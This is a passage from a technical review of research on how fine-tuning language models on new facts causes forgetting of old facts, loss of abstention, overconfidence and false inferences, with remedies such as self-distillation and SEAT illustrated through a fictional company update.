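where $S$ is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old key and all the new ones, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. With the same average overlap, 100 times as many facts would cause 10 times the disturbance. The model loses an old fact when the disturbance exceeds the correct answer's lead over its nearest rival, so less secure facts should go first. The results agree. Accuracy on facts that the model had known only some of the time fell by about 21 points, compared with 13 for the best-known facts.

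The formula does not fit every result, however. A million random identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 give a sum of at least $0.45^2 \times 1{,}000{,}000$, or about 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, the sum cannot exceed 10,000, even if every similarity is 1. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused at most 4 points of loss, while the name-like places caused 10.3. This may be because the measured similarities include features that nearly all of the model's vectors share and that have little effect on its answers. The derivation also assumes that each new fact has a different answer, but the experiments reused the same countries many times. Kaplan and colleagues offer the account only as a qualitative guide, and the formula is not a reliable way to predict how many facts an update will erase.

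### Training only the attention layers

Kaplan and colleagues tested a simple remedy for operators who want a model to learn only a format or style from its training data. They trained the attention layers and froze everything else. They used 8,000 real facts that the model knew well and 8,000 that it did not know.

Training only the attention layers taught the 1.5B model the question format but only 1.0% of the new facts. Its accuracy on known facts outside the training data was 93.1%, compared with 78.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Training only the feed-forward layers taught the model 94.1% of the new facts but gave almost no protection to the old ones, on which it scored 78.2%.

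Like early stopping, freezing protects old facts by blocking new ones, so it would not help Tarnwick's operator. It may also be less reliable in larger models. In an appendix on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the researchers report that the models still forgot old facts when all the attention weights were trained. They prevented this only when they trained just one type of weight matrix in the attention layers.

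### Learning new facts with self-distillation

Kaplan and colleagues tested self-distillation for cases where the operator wants the model to learn the new facts. They first trained the model for one epoch on known facts so that it learned the question format, then saved a frozen copy as the teacher. They continued training the original model, the student, on the known and unknown facts together, with a penalty when its output probabilities moved away from the teacher's.

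The penalty uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

It is zero when the two sets are identical. Suppose the teacher gives Italy 90% and Greece 10%. If the student gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4}\approx 0.23.$$

If the student gives Italy 20% and Greece 80%, the divergence rises to about 1.15.

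At each token, the full training loss is

$$-\ln q(\text{correct token})+\lambda\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(P_\tau\,\|\,Q_\tau).$$

The first term teaches the new answer, and $q$ is the student's probability for it. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes the student for moving away from the teacher. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1. $P_\tau$ and $Q_\tau$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities after their scores are divided by a temperature $\tau$. The researchers set $\tau$ to 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so the most likely tokens count for more.

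The table compares self-distillation with several ways of limiting changes to the weights. It gives the best result for each method.

| Training method | New facts learned (%) | Accuracy on old facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Weight decay, which shrinks all weights | 90.9 | 80.4 |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 94.9 | 80.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.8 | 82.6 |
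| LoRA at rank 64 | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |

Accuracy on old facts had peaked at about 93%. Self-distillation therefore reduced the drop from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned nearly as many new facts as without it. Training on known facts alone preserved 95.8%, so some damage remained even with self-distillation. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, accuracy on old facts was about 95% with self-distillation and 85–86% without it.

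Elastic weight consolidation most heavily penalises changes to the weights that seem important for old knowledge. The standard version needs the old training data, which the researchers did not have, so they estimated importance from a sample of known facts. With a much stronger penalty, accuracy on old facts rose to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new ones.

The simplified memory suggests why general limits on the weights work less well. In the two-dimensional example, the total size of the change to the matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is 0.98 for Bergadena and 0.81 for the random identifier. A penalty on size would therefore be similar for the two updates, although only one of them causes the memory to put Milan in the wrong place. Self-distillation penalises changes in the scores of competing answers, which is where the damage occurs.

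A further test supports this explanation. Kaplan and colleagues applied the penalty only to the 76 tokens with the highest teacher probability at each position, about 0.05% of the vocabulary. This worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, with a loss of about 3 points. Using 76 random tokens left the loss at about 10 points, the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

The researchers also tried the remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses. They tested old knowledge with 229 questions and used another language model to compare the quality of the responses with that of reference answers.

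| Training method | Responses preferred to the reference (%) | Final accuracy on old facts (%) | Fall from the highest accuracy in any run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 38.8 | 82.0 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5 | 79.5 | 7.4 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3 | 85.2 | 1.7 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2 | 86.0 | 0.9 |

The remedies appear to work on ordinary instruction data, but the effects are small in absolute terms. The 7.4-point fall amounts to 17 questions, and ordinary fine-tuning ended only about six questions below the original model. The preference scores come from 200 instructions and vary by 1–2 points between runs, so the small advantage of self-distillation over ordinary fine-tuning may be due to chance. The researchers did not measure how many new facts the model learned from Alpaca.

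### Weakened attention and KnownPatch

Dang and colleagues attribute the problem to the model's attention. The invented people in their experiments come from a dataset they call Biography-Reasoning. It contains direct questions about each person's birth year, death year, university and main subject of study, as well as 12 kinds of reasoning task, such as deciding whether two people studied subjects in the same field.

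For each question, the researchers measured how strongly the model attended to the person's name just before it produced the fact. As the share of unknown facts in the training data rose, attention to the name and accuracy both fell. They suggest that the model came to rely on the wording of the question and attended too little to the person it was about.

A KL penalty meant to limit changes in attention kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their original values and reduced the errors. On questions about real people and places, the penalty improved accuracy even though attention to the names fell further, so it cannot have worked there by restoring that attention.

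The loss of accuracy spread mainly to questions with similar wording. After training on unknown facts in one reasoning task, accuracy fell by 25.6% on the same task, by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on questions with the same meaning but different wording.

The researchers' remedy, KnownPatch, places known facts at the end of training, as described in the previous section. Even when these facts made up only 5% of the training data, this worked much better than mixing them in at random. In the first version of the paper, Dang and colleagues reported that this 5% brought accuracy on real-world questions close to that of a model trained only on known facts.

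The researchers saw the same general pattern of damage after 20 epochs, when the model had learned over 95% of the new facts, as after three, when it had learned about half. But they tested KnownPatch only on old facts, so an operator would need to check that the model still recalls the new ones after the final stage.

Weakened attention and interference could be parts of the same process. Kaplan and colleagues saw the usual forgetting when they froze the attention layers and trained only the feed-forward layers, so forgetting doesn't require changes to the attention weights. Attention can still shift, because the feed-forward layers alter the vectors that later attention layers receive. Interference could therefore come first and weaken attention.

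Kaplan and colleagues kept the question wording fixed and changed the names, while Dang and colleagues changed the wording. Both found more damage where the new material resembled the old. The people in Biography-Reasoning also share 250 surnames, with about 12 people to each, which should make interference more likely.

Weakened attention cannot be the whole explanation, because Zucchet and colleagues saw old knowledge collapse while attention stayed stable. Measuring attention during training on Bergadena and on random identifiers would help show which change comes first, but neither group reports such a test.

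### Changing only a few memory slots

If interference is the problem, another solution is to store new facts in parts that the model rarely uses for old facts. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which a memory of 1 million slots replaced one feed-forward layer. Each token uses only a few of these slots.

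Updating every slot that a new fact uses still causes forgetting, because some of those slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The researchers therefore ranked the slots by

$$\text{share of current memory use}\times\ln\frac{1{,}001}{b+1},$$

where $b$ is the number of batches, out of 1,000 batches of general text, that used the slot. A slot that appears in all 1,000 scores zero, however often the new fact uses it. The researchers updated the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step and froze the rest of the model.

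In one experiment, researchers taught a model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, using several paraphrases of each, and then tested it on Natural Questions, a separate set of general questions. Its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, although all three methods taught the new facts about equally well.

These losses look much larger than those Kaplan and colleagues found, but the measures differ. Lin and colleagues report relative falls in F1, which measures how well the words of an answer match the reference, and their test includes questions the model could never answer. The ordinary model seems to have started with an F1 of only about 0.14, so a fall of 89% is about 12 points on a 100-point scale. In relative terms, the model in Kaplan's experiment lost about 16% of its peak accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, 10% after LoRA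 and 2% after self-distillation. We cannot tell from these figures whether sparse memory or self-distillation protects old facts better.

The 11% figure is also partly due to a different optimiser, the procedure that uses the slopes of the loss to change the weights. The researchers used the best optimiser for each method, but sparse memory fine-tuning still caused less forgetting when all the methods used the same one.

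The main practical obstacle is that most models have no such memory. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added one to an existing Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and report that the model learned new facts with minimal forgetting. Comparable evidence is not yet available for larger models.

### Replacing Owen Pell

Tarnwick's operator needs to replace a fact, and self-distillation may hinder this. If the teacher is certain that Pell is chief executive, the penalty pulls the student back towards Pell while the new example pulls it towards Marrant. For a single example with Kaplan's settings, the two effects balance when the student gives Marrant a probability of about 63% and Pell about 37%. With twice the penalty weight, the two names are equally likely. The operator could drop the penalty only for examples that deliberately replace a fact,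 although Kaplan and colleagues did not test this.

Another option is to show the teacher the new information. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher that sees a worked answer in its context and a student that sees only the question. The student writes its own responses and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for them. In Tarnwick's case, a teacher that had read the announcement should favour Marrant. The researchers tested new knowledge with questions about natural disasters in 2025, and report that the method taught more and caused less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning.

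In this version, the teacher is a running average of the student and changes during training, so the two can amplify each other's errors. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) tested a related method on a series of tasks and found that models trained with it forgot more than those trained with GRPO, an established form of reinforcement learning, and sometimes collapsed, partly for this reason. A frozen teacher like Kaplan's avoids this problem, but the operator would need to replace it after each update, or it would pull the model back towards outdated answers.

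Most of the detailed experiments used models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, but larger models can also lose old facts. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters lost 74% of its accuracy on one attribute of people it knew when all the training questions about that attribute concerned unknown people. Kaplan and colleagues tested self-distillation as a remedy, but only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

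The facts were also short, usually a single name, place or date. A real announcement might combine several facts, such as Marrant taking over on September 1, Pell becoming chairman and the finance director leaving. An operator would need to test whether the model learns each fact and connects them correctly.

Like the earlier experiments, these studies mainly test questions the model could answer before the update, so they do not show whether self-distillation makes the model more likely to name a head for Tarnwick's non-existent Lisbon office.

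## Does the model still admit what it does not know?

Tarnwick has no Lisbon office, so a model asked who runs that office should say that it does not know. Tests with unanswerable questions show that an update can teach a model new facts almost perfectly and also make it stop admitting ignorance altogether.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep guessing because the usual tests reward it. Most tests score only accuracy, so an abstention scores no better than a wrong answer. OpenAI's summary for general readers, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, gives the example of a stranger's birthday. Guessing September 10 has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while abstaining always scores zero.

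Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. A developer who trains or selects models for high scores on these benchmarks will therefore tend to get one that guesses. Telling a model not to guess may not help. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, "if you know", it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

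They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $c$, the expected score for answering is

$$c-(1-c)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{c(1-t)-(1-c)t}{1-t}=\frac{c-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive only when $c$ is greater than $t$, so answering pays only above the threshold.

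For $t=0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25=3$ points. A model with an 80% chance of being right expects $0.8-0.2\times3=0.2$ points and should answer. With a 70% chance, it expects $0.7-0.3\times3=-0.2$ points and should abstain. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that penalty corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

The rule works only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. A model that is right 70% of the time but behaves as if the figure were 90% will answer anyway and lose points.

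### How training examples shape the guesses

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to guess even though it awards no points. Kang and colleagues suggested in 2024 that when a model cannot work out the answer to a training question from what it knows, it can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. The best it can do without using the question's content is the "blind guess".

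$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_P\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the training answer to question $i$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $P$ is a single set of probabilities for all the unfamiliar questions. If those questions all come with names, the best blind guess is a plausible name. If they all come with "I don't know", it is "I don't know".

Kang and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on three versions of TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The first gave the correct answer to every question, and the resulting model made more mistakes as the test questions became less familiar. The second replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and the resulting model abstained more often as questions became less familiar, instead of making more mistakes. The third contained just as many "I don't know" answers but attached them to questions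 at random. That model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

Abstentions in the training data therefore need to be paired with questions that the model cannot answer. Tarnwick's operator would do the opposite, because "Who runs Tarnwick Instruments?" is an unfamiliar question paired with a specific answer. An update made up entirely of such examples contains no case in which abstaining is correct.

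### Learning new facts and losing abstention

In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would still abstain after such an update. They used the chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which already abstained when asked about things they could not know. They trained each model on one of three sets of new facts: the terms of 20 invented contracts, the lives of 200 invented authors, or real news from the first half of 2025. They then asked each trained model 187 questions about things that do not exist, such as the rules of an "imaginary sport" with a nonsense name.

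The table gives the percentage of these questions on which human judges found that the model properly acknowledged its ignorance.

| Training method | Llama: contracts | Llama: authors | Llama: news | Qwen: contracts | Qwen: authors | Qwen: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LoRA | 0.0 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 15.2 | 5.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 1.6 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 14.7 | 3.7 |
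| Replay | 80.6 | 48.7 | 65.4 | 63.9 | 73.3 | 78.0 |
| SEAT | 95.4 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

All five methods taught the new facts, scoring at least 0.98 out of 1 for word overlap with the training answers. Full fine-tuning scored 1 and removed abstention completely. An automatic search for common admissions of ignorance also found none, so the judges' strictness does not explain the abstention scores of zero. The judges did not accept a bare "I don't know" that ignored the content of the question.

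Fine-tuning on the invented contracts also made Llama less likely to admit ignorance about unrelated subjects. Cardinal Kevin Farrell announced the death of Pope Francis on April 21, 2025, after Llama's training cutoff. Before fine-tuning, Llama said it was not aware of any death Farrell had announced that day. After full fine-tuning, it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy", and the LoRA version named Ringo Starr.

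Replay worked much better than LoRA. In this experiment, replay meant mixing in questions the model could not answer, with abstentions as the training answers. Kang and colleagues found this pairing effective, but the results varied widely between datasets.

### How SEAT works

SEAT, short for Sparse Entity-Aware Tuning, needs no examples of abstention. It combines two changes to ordinary fine-tuning.

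The first is a sparse update. The researchers chose 80% of the weights at random and froze them, so each training step was

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\,m\odot\nabla\mathcal{L},$$

where $\theta$ is the list of weights, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ the slope of the loss for each weight. The mask $m$ contains a 1 for each weight that can change and a 0 for each frozen one, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The purpose is to limit how far the model's internal vectors move on questions that have nothing to do with the update.

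The second is a penalty on inputs with swapped names. For each training example $x$, the researchers made a copy $\tilde{x}$ in which a random invented name replaced the subject. They then trained the model with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new facts}}+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{original}}(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})\,\|\,p_{\text{updated}}(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})\bigr),$$

with $\gamma$ set to 1. The first term teaches the new answer. The second penalises the updated model for responding to the invented name differently from the original model.

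The example would teach the model that Ilse Marrant runs Tarnwick Instruments. Its copy might contain the question "Who runs Oskelby Instruments?", and if the original model answered that it had no information about that company, the updated model should too. The penalty never applies to the question about Tarnwick, so unlike the self-distillation that Kaplan and colleagues tested, it should not push the model back towards answering "Owen Pell". However, Shen and colleagues tested only adding facts, not replacing them.

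The penalty and the sparse update both helped preserve abstention. When Llama learned the contracts, abstention was 63.0% with the penalty alone, 80.6% with the sparse update alone, and 95.4% with both. Freezing the weights that mattered most for abstention raised the sparse-only figure to 90.5%, but the researchers had used the test questions to identify those weights. When the penalty was also used, the choice of which weights to freeze made little difference.

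The penalty seems most useful for questions close to the new facts. When asked for the delivery address in a contract that was not in its training data, the model with only a sparse update invented a street in Brussels, while the SEAT model replied that it had no information about the contract.

Words such as "imaginary" make some of the 187 questions easier to recognise as unanswerable. The researchers therefore also tested models trained on the contracts with questions about the invented authors, and models trained on the invented authors with questions about the contracts. SEAT still abstained on 91–96% of these. It also correctly answered 99.1% of questions about well-known facts, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, so it does not abstain from everything. These results don't show whether it also abstains on facts that the model knows less securely.

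The model may stop abstaining even though it still has the information it needs to do so. Shen and colleagues plotted the model's internal vectors and found that known and unknown questions formed separate groups before full fine-tuning but were mixed together afterward. But *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) found that a simple classifier could still use a fine-tuned model's internal signals to distinguish known from unknown questions. Abstention also recovered substantially after only 60 further training steps on suitable examples. The two results are compatible because a plot shows only a few of the directions in which the vectors can differ.

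### Training only on what the model knows

Operators often fine-tune a model to follow instructions, without meaning to add facts. In that case, they can remove from the training answers anything the model does not know. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of doing this, using Qwen 3 4B and 3,468 conversations written by volunteers.

FLAME replaces the training answers to factual questions with answers generated by the base model. This assumes that those answers contain only facts the model has already learned, but they may also contain made-up claims, which training then reinforces.

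**UNIT-cut** keeps the original answer except for claims to which the base model assigns a low probability. This takes little compute, but the probability also depends on how the claim is worded.

Like FLAME, **Evidence Rewrite** starts from the base model's own answer. It checks each claim against Wikipedia, and another language model then writes a new answer from the supported claims.

**Recall Rewrite** starts from the original answer and tests whether the base model can recall each claim. A second language model writes five questions about each claim, and the base model answers each question twice. The claim stays if at least two questions get a matching answer and at most two get a contradictory one. The second model then rewrites the answer without the failed claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains. This removed 20.6% of the claims that required knowledge and turned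 302 answers into refusals.

Becker and colleagues asked the resulting models for short biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia. The numbers of unsupported claims below can be calculated from the other two figures.

| Training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims (approx.) | Supported share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0 |
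| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2 |

Recall Rewrite gave the highest share of supported claims, but the model refused to write about half of the people and produced only about half as many supported claims. The refusals were mostly well placed, since almost all were for people about whom the ordinary model had made things up. UNIT-cut removed fewer false claims, but it also removed almost no supported ones.

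Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage depends on the refusals in its training data. When the researchers reduced these from 302 to 100, the model refused only 66 biographies. Its supported share fell to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT-cut's, with about 2,000 fewer supported claims.

Refusals alone don't explain the result. In another experiment, Becker and colleagues kept 302 refusals in every training set and changed only the share of known claims in the other answers. With only known claims, the model refused 214 biography requests, and 51.8% of the claims it made were supported. With an equal mix of known and unknown claims, it refused 13, and 39.5% of its claims were supported. With only unknown claims, it refused 4, and 39.1% were supported. This fits Kang's results with randomly placed abstentions. If the training data also contains confident answers about things the model does not know, it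 cannot learn to connect refusing with not knowing. The training answers also differed somewhat in length, and the researchers tested only one model.

Recall Rewrite would be the wrong tool for Tarnwick's update because it would delete the claim about Ilse Marrant as unknown. It could still be useful for the other instruction data the operator trains on.

### How counting refusals as correct flatters a method

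Becker and colleagues also report FActScore, the supported share averaged over all 500 biographies. Their version counts a refusal as 100% supported. Recall Rewrite raised this score from 34.1 to 76.4, which looks like a far larger improvement than the rise in the supported share from 36.0% to 56.2%.

The 252 refusals contribute $252\times100=25{,}200$ points to Recall Rewrite's total of $500\times76.4=38{,}200$. The remaining 13,000 points come from the 248 biographies that the model did write, which average 52.4. The same calculation for the ordinary model gives 33.6. The 18.8-point difference applies to only 248 of the 500 people, so better biographies account for about 9 of the 42 points that Recall Rewrite gained, and even this may be partly because the model wrote about better-known people. The other 33 points come from scoring refusals as 100. If refusals counted as zero, Recall Rewrite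 would score lower than the ordinary model, at 26.0 against 33.3.

Neither scoring method suits every purpose. A model that refused every request would score 100 under the first and zero under the second. Becker and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting the number of refusals and supported claims, and they describe the result as a more conservative way of responding.

### When training makes a model abstain too often

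A cautious model may also refuse questions that it could answer. Becker and colleagues tested this with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, making the unanswerable ones by replacing words in real questions with invented concepts. Recall Rewrite raised refusals on the unanswerable questions from 50.7% to 79.1%, but its reported precision implies that refusals on the answerable ones also rose, from about 24% to 47%. The share of all questions handled correctly rose only slightly, from 63.3% to 65.9%. In a separate instruction-following test, the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, most of them requests for creative writing.

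Training a model to abstain can reduce its accuracy more on questions unlike those in the training data. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, tested R-Tuning, which trains a model to answer the questions it gets right and abstain on those it gets wrong. They trained the models on one set of fill-in-the-blank facts. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.5% on new questions from that set, and from 68.4% to 26.3% on TriviaQA. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 51.7% to 15.1%.

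Shen and colleagues found the opposite problem with R-Tuning: too little abstention. Their version added a statement of uncertainty after the answer, and the models that had learned new facts abstained on fewer than 20% of the unanswerable questions. Whether a method makes models abstain too often or too rarely can evidently depend on the details of the training data.

Inaccurate labels are one cause of over-abstention. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Purging the Gray Zone* that a model may get a question right by luck or wrong because of a formatting error. Labels based on a single answer would train it to guess in the first case and to abstain in the second. They used the model's internal vectors to predict which questions it could answer, and trained only on the quarter with the clearest predictions. On TriviaQA, a combined score for useful answers and correct abstentions rose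 from 74.4 to 77.1 for Llama 3 8B and from 75.0 to 77.6 for Qwen3 8B.

An and Xu's own remedy uses reinforcement learning. The model answers each question ten times and outputs either "sure" or "unsure". Training rewards "sure" when at least half of the answers agree in meaning, and "unsure" when fewer than half do. It separately rewards correct answers. This kept TriviaQA accuracy at 61.7% for Llama and 51.3% for Qwen, far above their accuracy with R-Tuning. Both models also did better at abstaining on questions they had originally got wrong.

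Developers have begun to include such training in full-scale models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using about 3% of the reinforcement-learning mixture to reward the model for answering when it knows a fact and abstaining when it does not. The developers report that it learned to abstain selectively, but that there was still a trade-off between accuracy and abstention. *DeclineCraft* (2026) found the same trade-off in models that received documents with each question.

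### Confidence after post-training

A model that still answers may also become overconfident. Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant, usually through supervised fine-tuning on instructions followed by reinforcement learning or a similar method. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to compare six open models before and after post-training. Average accuracy rose by 3.7 points, but average calibration error rose from 6.2 to 19.3 points. Presenting the questions in the usual chat format raised the calibration error further, to 22.0.

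The size of the effect varied widely. In the chat format, the error rose from about 6 points to 10.9 for Llama 3.1 70B and to 42.1 for Gemma 3 4B. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it came from a user, by an average of 16–27 points depending on the confidence measure.

Post-training does not always have this effect. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained an already post-trained Qwen3 4B model in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the model's calibration error to 3.4 points. After it, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 88% of the time, compared with 81% after reinforcement learning and 79% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

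*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) also found that the number of confident errors grew by as much as 13.7 times in the later stages of post-training. Becker instead found improvement over these stages in OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published a version from each stage. Refusals on the 500 biographies rose from 9 after supervised fine-tuning to 200 after DPO and 229 after reinforcement learning, and the supported share rose from 30.7% to 51.8%. The effect of these stages evidently depends on what they reward.

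None of these 2026 results isolates the effect of new facts, because post-training changes a model's style, format and knowledge together. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) comes closer. It reports that factuality in Qwen3 4B declined most in the setting it associates with new knowledge, but the settings also differ in training task, so new knowledge may not be the only cause.

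An earlier paper, *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025), did separate known from unknown training data, and found that the known data caused overconfidence while the unknown data improved calibration. This is probably because training keeps raising the model's confidence in answers it already gets right, whereas an unknown example lowers its confidence in a wrong answer. New facts therefore do not necessarily make a model overconfident. This finding does not contradict the SEAT results, since a model can be well calibrated on questions with real answers and still invent the rules of an imaginary sport.

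### Is abstention only a response to wording?

A model may sometimes abstain from questions it can answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion was true or false. Every question had a definite answer. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and average accuracy fell by 19.8 points. An irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" in place of "Unknown" had nearly the same effect. One model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

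Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, which the researchers take as evidence that the models could have answered all along. But guessing would get 50% right, so if the models knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew only about a third. Under Kalai's rule with a threshold of 75%, a model with a 66% chance of being right should abstain.

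The models also chose "Unknown" much more often when the premises did not settle the question, so they were not just responding to the extra option. In the Gemma 4 family, instruction tuning increased unnecessary abstention in the small models but had little effect in the largest ones. The extra option made little difference on multiple-choice questions about science and medicine, which are closer to the factual questions an operator would ask after an update.

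The same objection applies to SEAT. The original models may have abstained because the questions contained a nonsense word, in which case full fine-tuning removed a reaction to strange wording rather than an ability to tell what they knew. Shen and colleagues give only a few examples that suggest otherwise. In one, Llama abstained before the update when asked what role Rosen Zhelyazkov took on in January 2025, although the name is ordinary and the question has a real answer (prime minister of Bulgaria).

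A better test would use pairs of questions with the same wording, one of which the model can answer. For example, Tarnwick's operator could ask who runs the non-existent Lisbon office and who runs a real office whose head the model could name before the update. A model that abstains on both is probably reacting to the form of the question.

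## Why do new facts leak into unrelated answers?

After an update, a model may apply a new fact to unrelated questions. For example, Tarnwick's model might name Ilse Marrant as the chief executive of some other company. This differs from factual forgetting, where a model can replace a lost answer with any wrong one, because a leaked answer comes from the update itself. Ren and Sutherland, in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, suggest that this may be a general effect of fine-tuning, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts from the training answer to another.

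Leakage and forgetting can overlap, because a leaked fact may replace a correct answer. A tester who only counts lost answers would record both as forgetting, so they have to read the wrong answers to tell the two apart.

### False inferences from shared properties

Out-of-context reasoning means drawing conclusions from facts that were in the training data but are not in the context. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the term to a 2023 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it replied in German. The effect is not limited to facts. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a study in which training a model to give 19th-century bird names made it act in general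 as if it were from the 19th century.

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this process produces both valid and false inferences. Suppose the training data states that Alice and Raul live in the same country and that Alice speaks French. The fine-tuned model infers that Raul speaks French, which is reasonable. If the data instead states that Alice codes in Java, the model infers that Raul does too, although where people live does not determine which programming language they use.

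The researchers tested this on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They divided 100 invented names into five groups of 20 and gave each group a pair of properties, such as being born in Brazil and coding in Assembly. The training data included the first property for all 100 people but the second for only four in each group. They then tested whether the models would assign the second property to the other 16 in each group.

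The table shows where the expected answer ranked among ten candidates, with 0 as the top position. Ranking the five candidates of the right type first, in random order, would give an average of 2. Only the first column pairs properties that belong together. The second pairs cities with the wrong languages, such as Berlin with French.

| Model | City and its language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and disliked colour | Sport and music |
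|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

All the models made the valid inference almost perfectly. The false inferences were weaker and less consistent. Of the 20 results for unrelated properties, 17 were better than guessing, but only 10 were below 1. The researchers tried six learning rates for each combination and reported the one that produced the strongest inferences, so the table shows how strong the effect can be. An ordinary update might have a weaker effect.

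The valid inference is also weak evidence for a shared mechanism. The models already associated Paris with French before fine-tuning, so they could have answered correctly without learning anything from the four examples. The false pairings are better evidence, because the models could have learned them only from the new data.

The effect also appeared with real names. The researchers assigned birthplaces and sports to 500 real people, using ten random pairings. Guessing among the ten sports would give an average rank of 4.5, while the models averaged between 0.68 and 3.30, although Llama's results varied too much between runs to be informative.

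Tarnwick's operator could cause the same problem with true sentences. Suppose an update covers 20 new chief executives, and the announcements describe four of those at Leeds companies as accountants. If Tarnwick is also in Leeds, the model may call Marrant an accountant, although no document mentions Marrant's profession.

### Why training favours the shortcut

Huang and colleagues trace the effect to how a transformer divides its weights. An attention layer uses a value matrix to extract information from each token and an output matrix to turn that information into a contribution to the prediction. Multiplying the two gives a single matrix that does the same job.

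The researchers trained two versions of a small model with one attention layer, one with separate (factorised) matrices and the other with the merged matrix. Both could represent the same functions, and both fitted the training data perfectly. But only the model with separate matrices extended the second property to names that had appeared without it, and it did so when only one name in each group of four had appeared with both properties.

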